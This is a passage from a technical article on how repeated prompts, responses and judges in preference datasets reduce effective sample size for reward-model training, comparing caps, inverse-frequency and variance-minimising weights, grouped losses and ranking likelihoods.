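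where $\Delta$ is again the difference in scores. Two pairs with equal losses can have unrelated gradients, for instance if the responses in one differ only in length and those in the other only in politeness. The opposite also happens. When all scores are equal at the start of training, the gradient for A over C is exactly the sum of the gradients for A over B and B over C, so the third pair pushes the model in no new direction. All three losses are 0.69 at that point, as is every other loss in the dataset, so an $r$ for losses does not even exist yet.

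A researcher can summarise the similarity of gradients within prompts in one number by subtracting the overall mean from each gradient, then dividing the average inner product between the gradients of two pairs on the same prompt by the average squared length of a gradient. In a large network, this summary loses a lot of detail, since the gradients of pairs on one prompt may be very similar for a few parameters and hardly similar at all for the rest.

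### An average is not a reward model

The design effect concerns the precision of an average, so it is only a guide to what a neural network learns. A reward model trained on the 10,000 pairs, with their effective sample size of 237, will not necessarily perform like one trained on 237 independent pairs. The model may learn about tone, accuracy and formatting from the 640 pairs on one prompt, and some of that may carry over to other prompts. But it can also memorise those pairs, a harm that the formula leaves out.

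The formula also does not apply when two reward models are compared on the same pairs. A hard prompt raises the losses of both models, and much of its effect cancels in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* makes an exception for this case because correcting for clusters would widen the uncertainty, while sharing prompts reduces it.

### Prompts and judges at once

Pairs can share a judge without sharing a prompt, and the reverse. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed film ratings with the same structure, in which each rating belongs to a customer and a film. Owen's model adds a random effect for each customer, one for each film and a separate error for each rating. Applied to prompts and judges, it gives

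$$D = 1 + r_P\left(\frac{\sum_p n_p^2}{n} - 1\right) + r_J\left(\frac{\sum_j n_j^2}{n} - 1\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of pairs that judge $j$ labelled, and $r_P$ and $r_J$ are the shares of variance due to prompts and judges.

Suppose that 20 judges each labelled 400 of the 10,000 pairs and another 80 each labelled 25. The squares of these counts sum to 3,250,000, so the average pair shares its judge with 324 others. With $r_P = 0.1$ and $r_J = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 41.3 + 16.2 \approx 58$, and the effective sample size drops from 237 to 171. If judges also have opinions specific to a prompt, the design effect needs a third term of the same form for pairs that share both a prompt and a judge. This term is likely to be needed for Pick-a-Pic, where one user makes many choices on one prompt.

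Groups of raters can be clusters too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters working for the same vendor share instructions and working conditions. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give one judgement each. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to only 48 independent ones.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, must also account for both kinds of cluster. Owen calculated that resampling individual ratings, which ignores the clusters, would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000 in the Netflix data, which has over 100 million ratings. The pigeonhole bootstrap instead resamples customers and films separately and keeps the ratings that the sampled customers gave to the sampled films. This method slightly overstates the variance. *Bootstrapping data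 arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reaches a similar result by giving each customer and each film a random weight, then weighting each rating by the product of the two.

### The identifiers a dataset must release

These calculations need an identifier for the prompt, each response and the judge. The prompt identifier should also link the turns of a conversation. Response identifiers show how many pairs reuse the same response. SHP has post IDs for prompts and comment IDs for responses, but no identifiers for the people who wrote the comments or voted on them.

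Researchers can often reconstruct missing prompt and response identifiers by matching texts, but they cannot identify judges this way because a click contains no text to match. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs. A random code for each judge would be enough, without names or demographic details. A developer unwilling to release even that could publish the sum of squared per-judge counts and an estimate of $r_J$, which are the only information about judges that the two-way formula requires.

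## Limiting how much one prompt or person can contribute

Once a dataset has identifiers, a developer can cap how much any one source contributes. The cap can limit the number of responses taken from a thread, pairs kept for a prompt, prompts accepted from an author or judgements accepted from a judge.

Capping responses, as SHP does at 50 comments per post, is the least effective way to limit a prompt's contribution, because $c$ responses can still form $c(c-1)/2$ pairs. A developer who wants at most five pairs per thread has to cap responses at three, since four give six pairs. With a cap of ten, a thread with ten responses still has 45 times as many pairs as a thread with two.

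Capping the number of pairs per prompt directly limits each prompt's weight in the loss, but the remaining pairs may all contain the same response. The cap also doesn't limit the influence of an author who writes hundreds of prompts or a judge who works on all of them.

### Caps in use

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report accepting at most 200 prompts per user ID for the data behind InstructGPT. (An appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation, which is stricter if several people in an organisation have their own IDs.) The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, so one user could supply at most 0.6% of them. But contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so one user's 200 prompts could still produce up to 7,200 pairs. The cap didn't limit how much of the ranking one contractor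 could do.

Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, the dataset for its 2023 StackLLaMA tutorial, includes at most ten pairs of answers per question. Most StackExchange threads have too few answers to exceed that limit, so it affects only unusually long ones.

In 2023, Pick-a-Pic limited each user, who both wrote prompts and judged the results, to 1,000 interactions. The cap rose periodically, so a user who reached it could continue later. By the time Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, the app had collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, an average of about 152 each, far below the cap. The researchers describe the cap as a protection against misuse, along with bans for people who judged implausibly fast. Users also had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account, which made it harder to evade the cap with a new identity.

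Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, introduced a cap on repeated prompts in May 2024. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, explain that many first-time visitors type a greeting such as "hello". The platform reduced each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts to 25 occurrences, which removed about 8.6% of votes. If there were about a million votes at the time, these prompts had appeared about 110 times each on average. The cap was meant to improve the leaderboard, not a reward model. It probably removed little of value, since a vote between two replies to "hello" reveals little about either model. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, found that duplicates were still largely greetings.

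Explicit caps are harder to find in datasets from 2025 and 2026, many of which fix the number of responses per prompt in advance. *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of compar:IA, capped each conversation at one vote by keeping only the last decisive one. Few conversations had more than one decisive vote, so the cap removed little data.

Outsiders often can't limit how many votes each judge contributes to a live platform's data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data does not identify voters, and treats every vote as if it came from a different user. The platform itself has a security reason to limit votes per person, since an attacker in a simulation for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* needed only about a thousand votes to change the leaderboard. But enforcing a limit reduces privacy because, as *Practical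 Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, the operator must keep identifiers that it could otherwise delete.

### SHP's five-pair experiment

Stanford's 2023 dataset card for SHP describes the most direct test of a cap. The researchers trained the language model FLAN-T5-xl to predict preferences on askculinary, the cooking subreddit. They then trained it on a smaller set, limited to five pairs per post and to pairs in which the preferred reply had at least twice the other's score. The smaller set gave higher accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, with "no real downsides" according to the card.

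This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on less data, but it is weak evidence about the cap's effect because the researchers added the cap and the filter together. The filter alone could explain the gain. A reply with twice the votes is more likely to be the one most people prefer, so the remaining labels are probably cleaner. The cap could also explain it, since a model trained on five pairs per post has less to memorise. The gain on close test pairs fits both explanations.

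The filter is also a rough measure of preference strength. A reply with 4 votes passes against one with 2, a difference of two votes, but a reply with 100 votes fails against one with 60.

Separating the two effects would take four training runs: one with neither change, one with only the cap, one with only the filter and one with both. All four should use the same number of pairs, and each should be repeated with several random seeds. Even then, the result would cover only one model on one subreddit.

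### A cap of five on 10,000 pairs

The case for capping is clearer in theory. In the earlier example, 900 prompts had two pairs each, 90 had 20 and ten had 640. A cap of five leaves 1,800 + 450 + 50 = 2,300 pairs, whose squared counts sum to $900 \times 4 + 100 \times 25 = 6{,}100$. If the developer picks the pairs to keep at random, the within-prompt correlation $r$ stays the same. At $r = 0.1$,

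$$D = 1 + 0.1\left(\frac{6{,}100}{2{,}300} - 1\right) \approx 1.165, \qquad \frac{2{,}300}{1.165} \approx 1{,}974$$

Discarding 77% of the pairs therefore raises the effective sample size from 237 to 1,974. The gain shrinks as $r$ falls, and when $r$ is below about 0.008, the cap reduces the effective sample size.

| $r$ | No cap | Cap of 5 | Best cap | Effective sample size with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
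| 0 | 10,000 | 2,300 | None | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 7,079 | 2,296 | None | 7,079 |
| 0.01 | 1,951 | 2,263 | 70 | 3,595 |
| 0.05 | 462 | 2,125 | 21 | 2,494 |
| 0.1 | 237 | 1,974 | 9 | 2,025 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 1,538 | 3 | 1,564 |
| 1 | 24 | 867 | 1 or 2 | 1,000 |

Raising the cap adds pairs to every prompt that has reached it, which increases both the number of pairs and the design effect. The two effects balance when

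$$c = \frac{1 - r}{2r} + \frac{\sum_p n_p^2}{\sum_p n_p}$$

where the counts $n_p$ are those after capping. The second term depends on $c$, so finding the best cap takes some trial and error. But that term is always at least 1, so the best cap is at least 50 when $r$ is 0.01, and a cap of five can be the best choice only when $r$ is about 0.1 or more.

Developers rarely know $r$, so a moderate cap is safer. In this example, a cap of 20 gives an effective sample size of 3,440 at $r = 0.01$ and 1,856 at $r = 0.1$, both within 10% of the best possible. These figures measure the precision of an average, not a reward model's accuracy.

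A cap on prompts also doesn't reduce concentration among judges. In the earlier two-way example with 100 judges, the effective sample size was 171 before capping. If the prompt cap of five leaves each judge's share of the pairs unchanged, the effective sample size rises to about 474. Adding a cap of 50 pairs per judge raises it only to about 510, because that cap discards another third of the pairs. Recruiting more judges would increase it more than capping each judge's pairs.

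### Which pairs to keep

A developer who sets a cap also has to decide which pairs to keep. Suppose the cap is two pairs, and four replies (A, B, C and D) have 40, 25, 12 and 5 votes.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Replies covered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Any two of the six | Three in 80% of draws, four in 20% |
| Largest score gaps | A over D, A over C | Three, with A in both pairs |
| Each reply once | A over C, B over D | Four |

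Choosing pairs at random from a thread preserves its mix of close and one-sided comparisons. In long threads, it rarely uses the same reply many times. With five random pairs from a thread of 50 replies, there is about a 43% chance that no reply appears in more than one pair.

Choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps gives the most reliable labels, since only a large error in the votes could reverse them. But if one reply scores far above the rest, it will be in every pair. With the vote-score errors described earlier, five such pairs measure the top reply's lead about as precisely as 1.7 independent pairs. The training data also contains no close pairs, so the reward model is likely to learn score differences that are too large. That could be a problem in use, when it often has to compare two good responses.

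Using each reply once avoids the repetition that, according to Stanford's card, causes overfitting. But a thread with five replies then gives only two pairs, so the rule can allow fewer pairs than the cap. The developer can usually pair the replies in several ways and choose one that avoids very small vote gaps. The pairs in the table have gaps of 28 and 20 votes, whereas A over B and C over D would have gaps of 15 and 7. Without evidence comparing these rules on the same threads, using each reply once seems the best default for long threads, with random selection when a thread has too few replies to fill the cap this way.

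Research on related choices shows that which pairs a developer drops can affect a reward model's accuracy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on StackExchange pairs. The standard model correctly predicted 70% of held-out preferences. Accuracy fell to 59.5% when they kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident, about half of the total. It fell to 61.9% when they instead dropped pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones.

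Simulated judges nevertheless preferred the language model trained with the length-balanced reward model over the one trained with the standard reward model 57% of the time. Longer answers won about 60% of the original pairs, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher has an advantage on similar test pairs. Similarly, capping could lower accuracy on test pairs that are as concentrated as the original training data, yet still improve the language model. Singhal and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs per question, so their experiment doesn't test this directly.

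*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) has a cleaner design for studying selection. The researchers generated several responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They picked seven responses per prompt, from the lowest score to the highest, and formed all 21 pairings. For each pairing, they built a dataset with one pair per prompt and trained a language model on it with DPO. Since the number of pairs per prompt is constant, only the choice of pair can explain systematic differences between the 21 models. The same design would work for reward models trained on forum threads.

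### What a cap removes

A cap of five pairs per prompt discards over 99% of the pairs on the ten largest prompts in the example, so it is likely to lose any rare comparisons among them. Suppose ten of the 640 pairs on one prompt compare a blunt correct answer with a polite wrong one. Five pairs chosen at random would include at least one of these only about 8% of the time. A developer who knows such pairs matter can reserve places for them, but has to identify them first.

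Capping also changes the mix of topics, because some topics attract longer threads. SHP's 62,888 askengineers pairs come from at most 7,500 posts, so a cap of five pairs per post would leave no more than 37,500 of them, a cut of at least 40%. A subreddit with short threads would lose much less and make up a larger share of the capped dataset. To avoid this, a developer could set a different cap for each subreddit or sample the subreddits in fixed proportions after capping.

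Whether the new mix is better depends on what the reward model is for. Suppose people prefer the longer response 70% of the time on the ten largest prompts and 50% of the time on the others. A model that learns one probability for all prompts would learn 63% from the full data and 50% from the capped data. If future users will ask about those ten topics as often as they appear in the full data, 63% is right and the cap introduces a bias. The cap removes a bias if each of the 1,000 prompts is equally representative of future prompts, because the right figure is then about 50%.

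### The trade-off in differential privacy

Statisticians have studied caps most closely in differential privacy, a way of publishing results without revealing whether any one person's data contributed to them. The method adds random noise in proportion to the largest effect one person could have. A lower cap therefore requires less noise but distorts the data more.

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, begin with a simple sum. Person $i$ contributes an amount $x_i$, and the cap reduces any amount above $T$ to $T$. The expected error is then at most

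$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\, x_i - T)$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The first term is the noise and the second is the bias, meaning the amount that the cap removes. Raising $T$ by one adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the noise and restores one unit for each person above the cap. The best cap therefore affects about $1/\varepsilon$ people, however large the dataset is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about ten people. The researchers confirmed on 20 million film ratings that fixed rules, such as capping at the median, work well only at particular values of $\varepsilon$. The best cap for preference pairs similarly depends on $r$.

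For a model trained on capped data, their error bound has three parts. The first is bias, which arises because capping changes each person's share of the data. It disappears if the model's expected loss is the same for everyone. The second depends on sample size and grows as the cap discards more data. The third is privacy noise, the only part that a lower cap reduces. In simulations with Pareto-distributed contributions, the best cap limited the contributions of only two to eight people.

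An ordinary reward model has no privacy noise, so these results don't justify capping preference data. In the theory, a prolific person's large share is correct because the goal is good performance on future data from the same mix of people. The reason to cap a reward model's data is a different goal, good performance on new prompts and new people. The problem with letting one source contribute too much is then dependence within a prompt rather than privacy noise. The warning about bias still applies, since Amin and colleagues note that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones.

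Later work in this field offers alternatives to capping counts. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds the combination of limits on the number and size of each person's values that minimizes worst-case error. For a reward model, limiting size could mean restricting how far any one pair can move the parameters. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. Similarly, a developer can reduce the weight of a prompt's pairs instead of deleting them.

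## Weighting pairs and grouping them by prompt

Weighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts in the loss. Grouping puts all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. OpenAI combined the two in 2022 for InstructGPT's reward model, and several later projects have borrowed from its loss.

### OpenAI's grouped loss

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked its contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. They then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one element of a batch, the set of examples used for one model update. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy and loss on validation data. OpenAI had split its data by user, so the improvement was measured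 on prompts from people who had written none of the training prompts.

Written as a sum over $S$ prompts, where prompt $p$ has $K_p$ responses, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{p} \frac{1}{K_p(K_p-1)/2} \sum_{(c,\,r)\,\in\, p} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_p, y_c) - r_\theta(x_p, y_r)\big)$$

The inner sum runs over all the pairs from the prompt, and the fraction in front of it turns that sum into an average.

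According to a footnote, shuffling did harm because each response in a ranking of $K$ can drive $K-1$ separate updates when every pair is a separate data point. The model already tended to overfit after one pass over the data, and repeating a response within a pass had a similar effect to training for several passes. Grouping also saves computation. Scoring a ranking of nine responses together takes nine runs of the model, one per response, whereas scoring its 36 pairs separately takes 72.

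Ouyang and colleagues' account is a practitioner's report with no figures for the gain in accuracy or loss, so readers can't tell how large it was.

### Timing and weight

OpenAI's method groups pairs by prompt, which changes when the model trains on repeated text, and divides by the number of pairs, which changes how much each prompt counts. A developer can do either without the other.

Suppose a prompt has nine responses. In shuffled data, each response appears in eight pairs scattered through the training pass, and by its second appearance the model has already adjusted to its exact wording. With grouping, the model scores all nine responses once and is updated once, using all 36 comparisons. If updates were tiny, eight separate updates on a response would add up to almost the same change as one combined update. Grouping makes a difference only because real updates are large enough to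 affect the ones that follow.

Grouping pairs by prompt can also reduce the number of updates. If each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 training prompts had nine responses, one pass through the data would take about 18,600 updates in batches of 64 pairs, but about 520 in batches of 64 prompts. Part of the benefit of grouping could then come from training less, which a developer could also do by stopping early.

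Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs its prompt has plays a smaller role in OpenAI's data. Without division, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6. That difference is small compared with forum data, where one thread can have over a thousand times as many pairs as another. Grouping therefore probably explains most of OpenAI's gain, which is also the footnote's explanation. Another training run with division but with the pairs still shuffled would have settled the question.

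The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) provides a little more evidence for grouping, though it is again a practitioner's report. The developers trained a reward model on six responses to each mathematics problem, some right and some wrong. With $k$ right responses there are $k(6-k)$ pairs of a right and a wrong one, so a problem has five, eight or nine pairs. The developers computed the loss over all of a problem's pairs together, instead of separately, and divided it by the number of pairs. They report that this made training more efficient and more effective. Since the number of pairs hardly varied, most of any such benefit must have come from grouping.

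### When a prompt does not fit in a batch

Grouping requires enough memory to hold all of a prompt's responses. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe a workaround for a Chinese preference dataset. The larger part of the dataset has 27,861 prompts, averaging 5.3 responses and 12 comparisons each. GPT-4o judged each pair separately, so the labels do not come from a single ranking, but the same responses still appear in multiple pairs.

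Their training code fills each batch greedily, adding as many of the next prompt's responses as fit and moving the rest to later batches. The loss uses only pairs whose two responses are in the same batch, so splitting a prompt's responses across batches discards some of its comparisons. No response appears in more than one batch, which the researchers say reduces the risk of overfitting.

Splitting a prompt's responses across batches can lose many of its pairs. Suppose a prompt has five responses and the batch has room for three. The first batch then has three of the ten pairs and the next has one, so the model never trains on the other six. If four responses fit, the first batch has six pairs, but the fifth response has nothing to be compared with. Leaving the last places in a batch empty would avoid this but waste some computation.

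Wen and colleagues tested their choices in building the dataset, for instance by training on the human and GPT-4o labels separately, but they did not test the batching. The penalty they added on large scores to stabilise training could also reduce overfitting, so their good results are weak evidence about the effect of grouping.

The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) takes a prompt and all its responses as one long text and scores every response in a single run, so the responses can't end up in different batches. However, a response's score may then depend on the other responses, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each one alone.

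### Inverse-frequency weighting

Kirstain and colleagues weighted their pairs without grouping them. To avoid overfitting to a small set of prompts, they weighted each example by the inverse of its prompt's frequency. Each example from a prompt with 100 examples gets a weight of 1/100, so the prompt counts as much as one with a single example. They call their objective analogous to OpenAI's, but it reproduces only the division by the number of examples per prompt. Examples from one prompt can still be in different batches, and an image that wins ten times still contributes to ten updates.

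The model trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, or 512,000 examples in total. This was slightly less than one pass over the training set, so the model had little chance to overfit through repeated passes. It predicted 70.5% of users' choices on the test set, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The test set had one example per prompt, so it weighted prompts equally, as the training loss did.

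The paper reports no run with unweighted examples, so it is unknown how much the weighting contributed. An appendix tests a different change, treating the other images in the batch as extra rejected images, which lowered accuracy to 65.2%. None of these projects, from InstructGPT to Pick-a-Pic, published an ablation that isolates either grouping or weighting.

Inverse-frequency weighting also wastes computation on lopsided data. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, ten prompts with 640 pairs each take up about 64% of the training time but get only 1% of the weight. The uneven weights also make each update noisier, so a batch of 128 random pairs is only about as informative as 28 equally weighted ones. A developer can avoid both problems by picking a prompt at random and then one of its pairs. On average this gives the same loss, but every pair in the batch has full weight.

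The weights also depend on what the developer counts as a prompt. In HH's conversations, matching exact prompts gives every pair a count of one, so all pairs get the same weight. Counting pairs by conversation avoids this. If prompts are rephrased, the developer needs weights based on text similarity.

### Between equal pairs and equal prompts

Pairs can also be weighted in a way that falls between ordinary training and inverse-frequency weighting. Let a prompt with $n$ pairs have a total weight of $n^g$, with $g$ between 0 and 1, so that each of its pairs has a weight of $n^{g-1}$. Setting $g = 1$ gives ordinary training, where all pairs count equally, and $g = 0$ gives inverse-frequency weighting, where all prompts count equally. At $g = 0.5$, a prompt with 100 pairs counts ten times as much as a prompt with one.

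The design effect extends to any choice of weights. As before, $r$ is the correlation between pairs on the same prompt. An average over one prompt's $n_p$ pairs has a variance of $v_p$ times that of a single pair, and if the prompt has total weight $W_p$, then

$$v_p = \frac{1 + (n_p - 1)\,r}{n_p}, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{\big(\sum_p W_p\big)^2}{\sum_p W_p^2\, v_p}$$

In the example, 900 prompts have two pairs, 90 have 20 and ten have 640. With $r = 0.1$, the values of $v_p$ are 0.55, 0.145 and 0.101. Equal weight per prompt therefore gives

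$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.55 + 90 \times 0.145 + 10 \times 0.101} \approx 1{,}964$$

compared with 237 for unweighted pairs.

Equal weighting is still not the most precise choice. An average over two pairs is much noisier than an average over 20, yet both prompts count the same. The effective sample size is largest when each prompt's weight is $1/v_p$, or

$$W_p = \frac{n_p}{1 + (n_p - 1)\,r}$$

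This is the prompt's effective number of independent pairs, which at $r = 0.1$ ranges from 1.8 for the smallest prompts to 9.9 for the largest. These weights give an effective sample size of about 2,356, compared with 2,025 for the best cap in the previous section, nine pairs per prompt.

| $r$ | Equal pairs ($g = 1$) | $g = 0.5$ | Equal prompts ($g = 0$) | Variance-minimising weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
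| 0 | 10,000 | 3,718 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,951 | 3,411 | 2,174 | 4,161 |
| 0.1 | 237 | 1,957 | 1,964 | 2,356 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 1,005 | 1,618 | 1,686 |
| 1 | 24 | 372 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The variance-minimising weights give every pair equal weight when $r$ is 0 and every prompt equal total weight when $r$ is 1. Calculating them requires a value for $r$, but a rough guess works fairly well. Assuming 0.1 gives an effective sample size of 3,138 if the true value is 0.01 (75% of the best possible) and 1,516 if it is 0.3 (90%). As with caps, these figures describe the precision of an average, not a reward model's accuracy.

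### Different weights estimate different averages

The table compares like with like only if large and small prompts have the same expected value. If they differ, each weighting scheme estimates a different quantity. Suppose again that people prefer the longer response 70% of the time on the ten largest prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. A model that learns a single probability would learn the following, with $r$ set to 0.1 for the variance-minimising weights:

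| Weighting | Weight on the ten largest prompts | Probability of preferring the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pairs | 64% | 63% |
| $g = 0.5$ | 13% | 53% |
| Variance-minimising | 4% | 51% |
| Equal prompts | 1% | 50% |

As with caps, whether 63% or 50% is right depends on what future users will ask. The variance-minimising answer matches neither figure, because it weights each prompt by how noisy it is, not by how often users will ask something similar.

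The extra precision may not be worth this bias. If the goal is to estimate the average over prompts, the variance-minimising weights in this example have a bias of 0.6 percentage points and a standard error of 1.0, which give a typical total error of 1.2. Equal weighting has no bias and a standard error of 1.1, so its typical total error is also 1.1. Equal weight per prompt is therefore a sensible default for a developer who wants good performance on new prompts and suspects that long threads are unusual.

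### Labels that appear only once

Giving more weight to prompts with few pairs also gives more weight to mistakes in their labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the logistic loss keeps falling however far the model raises the third response's score above the first's. A language model trained against these scores would then favour a bad response.

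Reweighting does not solve this problem when the model can score each response freely. Multiplying the loss on the lone comparison by any positive number leaves the best-fitting score infinite, and a larger weight only makes the model approach it faster. The researchers instead soften the labels. In each pass, they update the model on the data, then move the labels towards the model's predictions. A label backed by hundreds of comparisons shapes the model before it softens, while a label that appears once has little effect. The method improved reward training in simulations and with neural networks.

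Zhu and colleagues say the root cause of reward models getting worse after one pass is that the logistic loss is poorly suited to long-tailed data. OpenAI's experience suggests there are other causes. Grouping the pairs by prompt does not change which scores fit them best, so it should not have helped much if rarely compared responses were the only cause. Repeated text and rarely compared responses can both cause overfitting, but they need different remedies.

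### The likelihood of a whole ranking

When the labels come from a ranking, a developer can avoid splitting it into pairs at all. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, presents this and splitting as the two usual ways to learn from rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,\, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_\theta(x,\, y_j)}}$$

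The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For four responses it has three terms: one for choosing A from all four, one for choosing B from the remaining three, and one for choosing C over D. Splitting the ranking into pairs would give six terms.

Under the ranking loss, prompts with longer rankings still count more. When all scores are equal, a ranking of four has 4.6 times the loss of a single pair, and a ranking of fifty has 214 times. Splitting the rankings into pairs would give 6 and 1,225 times. The ranking loss therefore reduces the dominance of long threads but leaves much of it, and a developer can still rescale each prompt's loss so that prompts count equally.

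Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses mathematically in 2023. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with bounded size, that each prompt comes from a fixed distribution, and that a judge ranks all $K$ of its responses according to Plackett-Luce. Their theorem for split pairs says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most

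$$\frac{C}{\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rankings, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be. This form leaves out a small regularisation term. It measures error only in directions that the data cover, so a feature on which the compared responses never differ does not count.

The bound for the ranking loss has an extra factor of $K^2$, or 81 for nine responses, which makes splitting look better. The researchers attribute this factor to a loose proof. Another theorem shows that the ranking loss is more precise in the limit of many rankings. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the ranking loss was more accurate as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

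The practical evidence is less clear. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under Plackett-Luce, but found that a method that split the same rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better. The paper also cites a proof that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry to small changes when preferences are nearly certain.

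*RewardAnything* (2025) includes a controlled comparison that favours keeping lists whole. Converting its training lists to pairs lowered accuracy from 81.9% to about 73%. However, it uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. Reading several responses side by side may help such a model for reasons unrelated to how much each prompt counts.

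### Weighting pairs drawn from rankings

A developer can also split rankings and correct the weights. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh derive weights for people who each rank some of a shared collection of $d$ items, possibly only in part. If a person ranks $\kappa$ items and an item's exact position $p$ is known, each pair of that item with a lower-ranked one gets a weight of

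$$\frac{1}{\kappa - p}$$

For a complete ranking of four, A > B > C > D, the three pairs that A wins get a weight of 1/3 each, the two that B wins get 1/2 each, and C over D gets 1. The weights therefore add up to 1 for every known position except the last.

Their main theorem assumes that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, that the true scores are bounded, and that the collector fixes in advance which positions people will reveal. Let $N$ be the total number of known positions. If $N$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1 - 3e^3/d^3$ the typical error per item is at most a constant times

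$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log d}{N}}$$

The constant is smaller when the comparison graph is well connected. A second theorem shows that when people rank all the items or only their top few, a simpler weight of $1/\kappa$ for every pair achieves the same rate with a better constant. A matching lower bound implies that, on a well-connected graph with bounded scores, no unbiased method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. In simulations of top choices, weighted pairs were as accurate as the full ranking likelihood, and both were more accurate than equally weighted pairs.

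With the weights from the main theorem, a complete ranking of $K$ responses has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and a total weight of $K-1$. The total weight therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, which corresponds to $g = 0.5$. This gives some theoretical support for square-root weighting of rankings, but the theorem is about estimating the scores of the ranked items, not predicting preferences on new prompts.

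The weights matter most when rankings differ greatly in length. In one simulation, 1,024 people each ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and another 81,920 people each chose between two. The long rankings supplied 93% of the pairs, so with equal weights the short comparisons contributed almost nothing. The corrected weights reduced the long rankings' share of the total weight to 9% and the squared error to about a tenth of its equal-weight value.

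Khetan and Oh also describe a condition that estimates from split rankings must meet to converge to the true scores under Plackett-Luce. For each position in a ranking, a developer must use either all the pairs between it and lower positions, with equal weights, or none of them. Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking breaks this rule. Suppose response A has a score of 1 and responses B and C have scores of 0, so A should beat B 73% of the time. Among rankings that place A and B at opposite ends, A comes first 83% of the time, so a reward model trained on those pairs would exaggerate A's lead.

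The simulation is the clearest controlled evidence for weighting, but its setting is unusually favourable. All the rankings covered the same 1,024 items, so a short comparison and a long ranking could correct each other directly. Pairs from different prompts in a preference dataset normally share no responses, so they cannot do this.

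## Clustering near-duplicate prompts and responses

Inverse-frequency weighting makes every prompt count equally, but it relies on identifiers that differ whenever the wording does. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with its own prompt identifier, and 400 of the prompts ask for help with a cover letter in different words. The effective number of prompts is 1,000 if each identifier is counted separately, but $1{,}000^2/(400^2 + 600)$, or about 6, if the cover-letter prompts are treated as one source.

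Exact matching misses much of the repetition in real prompts. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching flagged 5.8% of 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as duplicates, while a fuzzy method called MinHash flagged 31.3%. MinHash estimates how many three-word sequences two prompts share, and this test required an overlap of 90%. Changing one word in the middle of a prompt alters three sequences, so the prompt must be at least about 59 words long to still count as a duplicate. The method can therefore find long prompts with small edits, but it misses most rewordings of short prompts.

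Merging datasets adds more repetition. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes a pool of public preference data in which one portion had 24,806 pairs but only 14,662 distinct prompts after text normalisation. Two versions of UltraFeedback supplied 22,142 of those pairs, which probably explains much of the repetition.

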